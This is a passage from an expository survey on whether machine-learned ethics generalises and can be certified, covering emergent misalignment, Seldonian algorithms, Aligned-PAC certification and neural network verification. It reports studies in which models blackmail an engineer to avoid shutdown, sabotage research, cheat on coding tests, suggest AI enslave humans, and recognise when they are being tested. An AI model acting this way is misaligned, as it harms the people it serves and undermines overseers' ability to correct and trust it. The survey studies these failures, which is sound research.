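Several rules can do equally well on the training distribution, and which one training produces may depend on chance. Consider two rules for judging the staff of a care home. Under the first, an action is wrong if it harms a resident, and under the second, it is wrong if a resident complains about it. If the rules disagree on only one test case in 1,000, their scores differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. On a ward for people who cannot speak, the second rule would allow almost anything. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term underspecification for this problem, where models with equal scores on held-out examples behave differently in other settings.

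Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced an example in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on the same statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American political opinions. A few questions about fashion or politics are enough to distinguish these two models, whereas no choices of any kind could distinguish the opposite values in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

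Earlier video game experiments found the same problem in systems that act. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned to play CoinRun, a game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent skilfully ran to the end and missed the coin. It missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) scattered the training coins over the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. This small amount of variety was enough, but the researchers knew that the coin's position was the detail to vary.

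### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, can also change a language model's behaviour far outside the area covered by that dataset. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the publisher's notice of the later *Nature* paper, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it suggested that AI should enslave humans when asked for philosophical thoughts. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

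Emergent misalignment can be understood as a case of underspecification. The training examples fit both the narrow rule "put flaws in code" and the broad rule "harm people", and testing the model on more coding tasks would not show which rule it had learned. One of the original experiments supports this reading. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the broad effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course, so that it no longer implied that the author meant harm.

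Training on bad advice can make a model broadly misaligned, just as training on flawed code can. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write questions and wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on any of these sets caused broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on correct answers to the questions did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones, so removing only the obvious errors from a dataset would not solve the problem.

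The OpenAI researchers explain the effect by "personas". A model learns about many kinds of character from its original training text, and fine-tuning it on bad advice may strengthen its tendency to answer like a malicious one. They found a pattern in the model's internal activations that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In the 2026 paper on persona subspaces, blocking a small set of such patterns throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the patterns to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised its rate to as much as 45.4%.

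Interventions that work in both directions are good evidence that these patterns help to cause the behaviour, but the patterns don't fully explain which training data will trigger it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Training on text about villains may therefore matter less than training on replies like theirs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards, which suggests that the original training also plays a part.

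Other researchers attribute the effect to the intent that the data imply, or to the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says that these theories make competing predictions, but that nobody can yet choose between them because each rests on a different combination of data, models and training methods.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples completely reversed the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found an almost immediate recovery, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training replies. With the lengths equalised, the models became misaligned again when retrained on bad examples. The paper suggests that some reported effects may reflect features of the data and choices in the evaluation rather than a lasting change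 in the model.

Domingues and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions from the area of the training data and checked whether the models had merely become less capable. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. This suggests that the bad answers, not fine-tuning in general, cause the change, although the researchers ran each combination only once. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways.

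### The same case in different words

A shift can be much smaller than the move from code to philosophy. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways without changing the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the conflict. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault.

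Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than noise, because running the models again on the same post changed 4% to 13% of verdicts. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3% of them. Verdicts changed most often when nobody was clearly to blame. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted shifted verdicts towards blaming the narrator, and adding the narrator's own defence often had the same effect.

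Changing the instructions affected the verdicts more than changing the story did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied where the instructions appeared and whether the model explained itself before or after giving its verdict. Verdicts under different structured instructions matched only 67.6% of the time. When the researchers also let the models reply freely, all three verdicts matched in 35.7% of cases. Some of this disagreement probably comes from classifying the free replies. Another model sorted them into five categories, a task on which human annotators agreed only 66% of the time.

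The wording of questions, like the order of scenarios, can change people's moral judgements, according to evidence that Wasson and colleagues cite. So a high rate of changed verdicts doesn't show that models are worse than people unless people have judged the same material.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared models' judgements on different versions of dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and others replaced a stranger with a family member. These details arguably should affect a verdict. With these changes, nearly all of the 22 models tested became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, the average shifts were 8 to 12 points.

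However, most models changed their answers most when the benefits were explicit, while people changed theirs most when the person affected was family. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers as they did. Philosophers disagree about how much someone may favour their own family, so whether the models or the people responded better is an open moral question. But the order in which a question lists the options clearly should not affect the answer.

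Training can reduce this last kind of error without improving judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a language model by having it argue about moral dilemmas and score its own arguments. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after. But on a separate test, the model accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, 5.2% of the time before training and 7.5% after. When it was given each side of a conflict separately, about 44% of the time it still sided with whoever was speaking. Training made its answers more decisive and stable, but no more independent of the person asking.

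### Training on reasons and varied cases

If narrow training on bad examples can affect a model's behaviour more widely, good training might too. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of further training.

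| Further training | Approximate amount of text | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons given | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because in those examples a person faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the tests the model has to act for itself. This small dataset also gave better results than the larger ones on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

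Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. However, their comparison does not fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better replies overall. For the advice dataset, Claude reviewed each reply against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and then rewrote the reply. Without this step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The rewritten replies may also have been better in ways other than giving reasons.

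Li and colleagues tested a related method on open models. They trained the models on documents that explained a set of principles, then on short conversations that followed them. The rate of bad behaviour in tests similar to Anthropic's fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Neither kind of training alone came close to this, though for the second model, a much larger number of conversations with written-out reasoning did just as well without the documents. They also compared explaining five rules with adding more detailed rules. Both helped, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the detailed ones and 2% with explanations.

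*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads from one subject to another. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. In 44 of 53 evaluations, the new model did better than one trained on the usual data for the same amount of computing time, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant in 30 evaluations, and three showed a significant decline.

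In a more demanding version, all the added conversations were about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test of whether it would cheat at impossible coding tasks, its score for good behaviour rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1, a large improvement but still a poor result. This is strong evidence of transfer between subjects, because the comparison model received the same data for the other 95% of its training.

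Results are less encouraging when later training conflicts with earlier training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a model coding problems with faulty tests, so it could earn a reward only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny tried to prevent this by first training the model on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Misalignment was prevented when a short instruction during the coding practice told the model that cheating was acceptable there.

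Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical opinions, a connection the model had not made before, did influence what it learned later. Jose and Stastny therefore think that such documents can create new associations more easily than they can override old ones, such as the one between cheating and bad character. Their experiment also shows that a model's ability to defend a principle is weak evidence of how it will behave after further training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. In some studies the benefits of training on documents survived later reinforcement learning, but in others they tended to disappear once developers trained the model to reason at length.

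### Familiar cases and missing ones

Some researchers expect broad training to make most new situations familiar. A language model's training text covers a very wide range of human conduct, and developers can add varied examples of cases the model handles badly. In terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound, broader data bring the training distribution closer to the new one. The health experiment and the advice dataset suggest that developers need not cover every subject, because models can apply what they learn in one setting to another. Kutasov and colleagues got a small improvement by adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat training, although the model never needed the tools.

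Others reply that the cases missing from the training data are likely to be the rare ones where mistakes matter most. Suppose one request in a million involves a kind of emergency that nobody thought to write examples about. A random sample of a million requests has a 37% chance of containing no such emergency, yet an assistant that answers 100 million requests a day would meet about 100 of them. New uses also create gaps. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved largely because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, which had been adequate until people began to use models as agents. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

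How well a model handles an unfamiliar case depends largely on what is new about it. A model that has learned not to falsify safety records in hospitals and factories may well apply the lesson to a power station, even if no training example mentions one. The 2026 experiments give good reason to expect this sort of transfer, but less reason to expect good judgement when familiar considerations conflict in a new way, such as when keeping a patient's secret would endanger a whole town. Past labels may not settle which consideration should prevail, as with urgency and waiting time among kidney patients, so the model's answer may depend on arbitrary details of its training.

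## Can testing certify that a model meets ethical requirements?

A certificate is an independent party's statement that a product meets stated requirements. Suppose an auditor gives a model 3,000 independent test cases and it handles them all acceptably. At 95% confidence, this result shows only that the model's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail up to about 1,000 times a day.

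If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes m independent tests is (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.001 and m = 3,000, this chance is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. If a model passes all 3,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000. In general, the limit after m tests with no failures is about 3/m. One failure in the 3,000 tests raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

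The rule does not define what counts as a failure. Winter and colleagues have a certification scheme for low-risk uses of supervised learning. They say that an auditor has to check precisely defined requirements, although most certification also depends on the auditor's experienced judgement. "Treat patients with respect" is too vague to test. A testable requirement has a measure, a range of cases and a threshold for passing. For example, an assistant might have to keep diagnoses private in at least 99% of calls from people with no right to know them.

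### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a test of this kind into the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In ordinary training, a user who wants to rule out some behaviour has to add a penalty for it to the objective and work out how large the penalty should be. A Seldonian algorithm lets the user set the limit directly. Let D be the data, a(D) the model that algorithm a produces from them, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour, scaled so that any value above zero is unacceptable. The algorithm has to satisfy

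probability that g(a(D)) ≤ 0 is at least 1 − δ.

It works in four steps:

1. The user states the constraint g and chooses δ, the acceptable probability of breaking it.
2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
3. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that does well on the main objective and seems likely to pass the coming test.
4. It uses the other part to calculate an upper limit on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If the limit is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

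In an invented example, a developer wants a model to approve seriously harmful requests at most 2% of the time, with δ = 5%. The candidate approves 20 of the 2,000 requests in the second part of the data, or 1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the true rate, which is above 2%, so the algorithm returns "no solution found". At the same 1% rate, the algorithm would need about 15,000 requests to return the candidate. Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, gives a limit of 1.4% with 2,000 requests, so the candidate passes. But the normal distribution is only an approximation here, and Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on such reasonable but false assumptions.

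The research group's website, UMass' *AI Safety*, explains that the guarantee is probabilistic because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all. The site also explains that an algorithm must be able to return no model, because users may ask for the impossible, or for high confidence while supplying little data. Returning no model counts as safe, so an algorithm that never returned a model would satisfy every constraint. The guarantee must therefore come with evidence that the algorithm often finds a useful model.

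A developer who gets "no solution found" may be tempted to try again. Reusing the test data would turn them into training data, and even with fresh data, each further attempt gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If each of ten unsafe candidates has a 5% chance of passing its own fresh test, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the developer could limit the risk to 0.5% for each of the ten attempts.

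### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil, using scores from nine entrance exams to predict average grades over the first three semesters. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The average errors for the two groups differed by about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then required their algorithm to keep this difference to at most 0.05 with a probability of about 95%. Both versions of the algorithm met this requirement, and neither ever returned "no solution found".

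The researchers also predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, under five different definitions of fairness. The user of this algorithm types the constraint as a formula, such as

|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1.

FN is the false negative rate, here the share of students with averages above 3.0 whom the model predicts will not exceed 3.0. The Seldonian algorithm kept unfairness within the chosen limit in every trial, without a significant loss of accuracy. Two existing fairness methods each exceeded the limit under at least one definition of fairness.

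In the last experiment, an algorithm adjusted the rule that sets insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar. Although its objective penalised low blood sugar, a standard algorithm often chose rules that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found better rules with one to five months of simulated data.

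These are strong results for constraints on things that are easy to measure. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does not give machines a notion of morality, or prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. The user also has to choose between definitions of fairness. For example, equalising men's and women's average prediction errors allows lower predictions for women if their actual grades are lower, but equalising average predictions does not. The algorithm can enforce either rule, but its guarantee is no reason to prefer one over the other.

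### From blood sugar to harmful replies

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian method to small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They trained a reward model on people's judgements of which reply was more helpful, and a "cost model" on judgements of which was more harmful. They then trained the language models to get high rewards while keeping the average harm score below a limit stricter than the real one. Finally, they ran a safety test on separate requests to check the average harm score against the real limit.

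The method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials with δ set at 10%. By the zero-failure rule, this result supports a failure rate below about 10%, which just matches the guarantee. However, the researchers created the trials by resampling the same data, so the trials were not fully independent.

The meaning of "unsafe" is a bigger difficulty, because the test measures harm by the cost model's average score. A model can pass even if it sometimes gives a very harmful reply. If 99 replies score −1 each and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. The limit of zero is also questionable, because Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry formula, in which adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. People's comparisons can therefore show that one reply is more harmful than another, but not that either is harmful enough to score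 above zero. Chittepu and colleagues left out the extra loss terms that an earlier method used to push harmful and harmless replies apart.

The guarantee also assumes that users' requests resemble those in the data. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful requests may become more common and that users may reword them to avoid detection. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else trained. A hospital that buys a chatbot could still run only the safety test and reject the chatbot if it fails.

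### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short test that a person could give to any agent, much as an examiner gives every learner the same driving test. They represent the tester's values as a reward function. They call an agent exactly aligned if its behaviour earns the highest possible total reward under this function in every situation.

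A few questions can establish this under strong assumptions. The robot must be rational, in the sense that it always chooses the actions that earn the most by its own reward function. It must also calculate rewards as a weighted sum of features that the tester uses too. Let w′ be the robot's list of weights. In each situation, the tester compares a best action, a, with a worse one, b. Let Φ(a) and Φ(b) be the totals of each feature expected after each action, if everything afterwards goes as the tester would wish. The robot passes if

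w′ · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair. Brown and colleagues prove that a robot meeting all these conditions is exactly aligned. Many of the conditions follow from others, so the tester can drop them and check only the rest.

One of their examples is a robot on a small island. The tester gives 50 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each land square and 50 for each water square. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot here. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more land, and the other that it would rather cross land than enter water. A robot that doubled all three numbers would also pass, so the test does not have to find the robot's exact values, which is a harder problem.

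Exact verification is impossible if the tester can only watch what the robot does, because a robot that acts partly at random may choose well during the test and badly the next time it is in the same situation. Researchers have proposed approximate tests, such as checking the situations where a wrong action would do the most harm, but a misaligned robot can sometimes pass them.

They also prove that two tests can be enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments. The environments may differ in the available actions and their effects, but they must share the same situations and the tester's reward function. The tester must be able to construct any environment, and each test must reveal what the robot would do in every situation in that environment. The result depends mostly on the assumption that the robot is rational, so that all its choices follow from one reward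 function.

In a driving simulation with simulated human preferences, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate. Brown and colleagues consider their biggest assumption to be that the human and the robot share the same features, but argue that a neural network can learn complex features and that an approximate match may still give a useful test.

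Rationality is at least as doubtful for language models. The models that Wasson and colleagues tested often made moral choices that did not fit any single ranking. Six good answers from such a model are weak evidence that its seventh will be good.

### A distribution over requirements

A model can meet every requirement its developers wrote down and still violate others they would have endorsed. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) treats this as a problem of generalisation, in a framework called Aligned-PAC learning. A developer represents their intention by a large population of specific requirements, instead of trying to express all of it in one objective. The question is whether a model that meets the requirements used in training also meets others from the same population.

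Each requirement, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call a proxy, consists of a loss ℓ, a distribution of cases D and a threshold τ. Four invented requirements for a hospital's assistant illustrate this.

| Loss is 1 if the assistant … | Cases | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| reveals a diagnosis | Calls from people with no right to know it | 1% |
| refuses to answer | Harmless questions about medicines | 5% |
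| changes a patient's priority | Pairs of referrals that differ only in the surname | 2% |
| overlooks a sign of abuse | Messages that mention an injury in passing | 10% |

Let r_t(h) be model h's expected loss on the cases for requirement t. If T is the distribution from which the requirements come, the aim is to minimise

probability that r_t(h) > τ_t, where t is drawn at random from T.

Ordinary PAC learning is the special case with a single requirement, where the quantity to minimise is the expected loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car trained to imitate human drivers. It can improve its average score by predicting more accurately where people drive on a wide, empty road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. Separate thresholds prevent success in one area, such as imitation on an empty road, from making up for failure in another, such as avoiding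 hazards.

They also propose proxy-boosting, a way to train for many requirements at once. It starts with equal weights on the training requirements and trains a model to minimise the weighted average loss. It then tests the model on fresh cases, raises the weights of the requirements the model violates, and trains another model. After B rounds, the finished system picks one of the B models at random each time someone uses it. If training always works well enough, the system's expected loss is below the threshold on every training requirement.

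The theorem assumes that a single model could meet practically all the requirements with room to spare. That may be false in ethics, because a requirement to keep secrets can conflict with a requirement to warn people of danger. The number of models could also be a problem, since the formula gives about 25,000 rounds for 120 requirements, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 left after allowing for imperfect training. Fewer might work in practice. The guarantee applies to the average over the random choice of model, so some models may be bad, and it does not cover requirements outside the training set.

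### Estimating the mis-alignment gap

To check whether success extends to new requirements, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a mis-alignment gap. For each requirement, they take the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the threshold and square it, counting zero if the model meets the requirement. The gap is

G(h) = (average squared excess over all requirements in T) − (average over the training requirements).

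Suppose a model meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold by 0.3 on one in ten requirements in the wider population. The gap is 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. A small gap alone does not show that a model is good, because a model that fails equally often on old and new requirements has a gap of zero.

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw requirements at random, test the model on a few fresh cases of each, and average the squared excesses. By their formula, getting within 0.1 of the true gap with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 cases, including cases for the training requirements. That is still too imprecise to detect the gap of 0.009 in the example, and getting within 0.005 would take about 1.4 million new requirements.

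The simple method wastes cases because small samples make a model look worse than it is. If a model's true loss is exactly at a threshold of 0.5, its true excess is zero. But in a sample of ten cases, its measured loss will sometimes be above the threshold and sometimes below, and only the results above it count. The average squared excess is therefore 0.0125, however many requirements the tester includes.

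A better method combines many cheap tests with a few expensive ones. At level j, the tester draws a requirement and 2^j cases, then splits the cases into halves with average losses A and B. Writing L for the squared excess, the tester calculates

L((A + B)/2) − (L(A) + L(B))/2.

The correction at each level estimates how much the result changes when the number of cases per requirement doubles. Adding the average correction from every level to the result for single cases gives the same expected answer as testing every requirement on the largest number of cases. The corrections vary less at higher levels, so the tester needs fewer of the ones that use many cases. The total number of cases needed for an accuracy of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³.

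Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on order 1/ε² for either the number of cases or the number of new requirements, where ε is the margin of error. As with Hoeffding's inequality, halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases.

### A certificate from 4,200 cases

An auditor who only wants to know whether serious violations are rare can use a much cheaper test. The auditor draws n requirements at random, tests the model on k fresh cases of each, and accepts the model only if its measured loss is within the threshold on every requirement. Let s be the share of requirements that the auditor is prepared to see violated by more than a margin γ, and let δ be the acceptable chance of passing a model that exceeds this share. It is enough to take

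k = ln 2/(2γ²) and n = 2 ln(1/δ)/s, both rounded up.

Suppose the auditor will tolerate a model that violates up to 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, and wants 95% confidence. Then k = 0.693/0.02, which rounds up to 35, and n = 2 × 3.00/0.05, which is 120. The test takes 120 × 35 = 4,200 cases.

By Hoeffding's inequality, a test with 35 cases has at least an even chance of exposing a violation larger than 0.1. If more than 5% of requirements have such violations, testing a randomly chosen requirement has at least a 2.5% chance of exposing one. The chance that all 120 requirements pass is then at most 0.975^120, or about 4.8%. This is the zero-failure rule applied to requirements instead of cases. If each test were certain to detect a violation, about 60 requirements would be enough. If requirements are hard to write but cases are easy to collect, an auditor can use 64 requirements with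 150 cases each.

A model that passes may still violate up to 5% of requirements by any amount, and all the others by up to the margin of 0.1. For example, an assistant that is supposed to reveal diagnoses in at most 1% of calls could do so in 11% and stay within the margin. Reducing the margin to 0.001 raises the number of cases per requirement to about 347,000, and the total to nearly 42 million. For a requirement with a threshold of zero, the auditor can use the zero-failure rule directly, and 693 cases give an even chance of exposing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

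The test can also reject models that meet every requirement. Suppose each requirement allows a failure rate of 5% and a model's true rate is 2% on each. With 35 cases, two failures are enough to fail a requirement, so the model passes each one about 85% of the time. Its chance of passing all 120 requirements is about two in a billion. It would need a failure rate of about 0.3% to have a roughly even chance of passing them all. With 1,000 cases per requirement, a model with a 2% failure rate would almost certainly pass, but the test would take 120,000 cases.

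Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that the 95% is not the probability that a model that passes is acceptable. If developers submit 90 bad models and 10 good ones, and all the good ones pass, 4 or 5 bad ones may pass too. Nearly a third of the certified models would then be bad.

### Assumptions behind the certificate

The requirements have to capture what people intend. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution, and they leave how to construct it as an open problem. If nobody includes a requirement about cruelty to animals, a model can pass every test while recommending it. If a requirement about torture is included with a probability of one in a thousand, a random sample of 120 requirements has an 89% chance of leaving it out. Giving grave requirements more weight is a moral decision, and so is setting each threshold. Someone also has to judge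 whether each reply counts as a failure, so a prejudice shared by the judges can let bad conduct pass.

People may agree much more easily on many specific requirements than on a complete theory of ethics. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both require an assistant not to reveal diagnoses to strangers. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the model under test.

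The auditor must also sample requirements and cases independently. A list of the first 120 requirements that come to mind is not a random sample, and if it consists of 12 ideas with ten wordings each, it provides little more evidence about the population than 12 requirements would. Cases can repeat one another in the same way, as the reworded rules of thumb in Delphi's training data do.

The model must be frozen before testing starts, so a developer who corrects its failures needs new requirements for the next test. Updating the model after certification also creates a different model, even if the change seems as narrow as the fine-tuning on insecure code.

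Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models ranked a test transcript as more test-like than one from real use about 76% to 89% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, but also a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. An auditor could instead score a random sample of replies from real use, but by then the model's failures would already have affected people.

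## Can ethical behaviour be proved mathematically?

A model may pass every test an auditor runs and still fail on an untested case. Formal verification can rule out such failures for some precisely stated properties, by proving mathematically that a system satisfies them on every input in a given set. Tools can now produce such proofs for some neural networks, but only ones far smaller than today's language models. Proving that a model behaves ethically would also require a precise statement of ethical behaviour, which is harder to produce than the proof.

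### Covering every input

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has one hidden unit,

h = max(0, 2a − b),

and its output is 1 − 0.3h. The property to prove is that the output never falls below 0.4. Nobody can test every pair of inputs, because there are infinitely many. But 2a − b is lowest when a = 0 and b = 1, which gives −1, and highest when a = 1 and b = 0, which gives 2. The unit replaces negative values with 0, so h lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0.4 and 1. This proves the property for every input.

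The calculation follows ranges of values through the network instead of single values. With more units, the range it gives for the output can be too wide. For example, a network with a second unit, k = max(0, 2b − a), could have the output 1 − 0.3h − 0.3k. Each unit lies between 0 and 2, so the ranges give a lower limit of 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. The true minimum is 0.4, because h reaches 2 only when a = 1 and b = 0, and k is then 0. Computer scientists call a method sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Following ranges is sound but incomplete, since here it fails to prove that the output stays above 0.3, which is true.

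One remedy is to divide the square of possible inputs into smaller squares and analyse each separately. The lower limit rises to 0.1 with 4 squares, 0.25 with 16, and 0.325 with 64, which is high enough to prove the property. Using 64 squares means dividing each of the two inputs' ranges into eight parts. Doing the same for 30 inputs would take 8³⁰ boxes, or about 10²⁷.

Another remedy is to split the problem into cases according to whether each unit is at zero or above it. Within each case the output is a weighted sum, so its exact minimum is easy to find. Two units give at most four cases, but 100 units can give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is reliably fast on large ones.

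### What current tools can handle

Developers of verification tools have compared them in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools from eleven teams. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams the year before. The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, an input that breaks it. The winning tool combines the two ideas above. It first calculates tighter limits than simple ranges give and, where those limits are not enough, splits the problem into cases.

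The networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. The largest was an image classifier, and Delphi, with 11 billion weights, is about 80 times its size. Difficulty also depends on how much the input may change, and some of the classifier's verification problems allow a change to only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are especially hard to verify. One benchmark uses two transformers that classify small images. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 weights, to make verification feasible.

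Many of the problems concern robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. For the two transformers, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that changing every colour value in an image by up to 1/255 does not change its classification. A stable answer can still be wrong, and these networks misclassify about 40% of unaltered images.

Robustness is also harder to define for text. One benchmark uses a sentence classifier with about 4,000 weights, which takes each sentence as 30 numbers. A robustness proof might cover every set of numbers close to those for "I lied to my sister". Many of those sets correspond to no sentence, and a paraphrase with the same meaning might have numbers outside the range.

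Individual fairness is closer to ethics. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) defines it as treating similar individuals similarly, so that features such as gender or race do not influence a prediction. For a network f, a strict version is

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ that differ only in the sensitive features.

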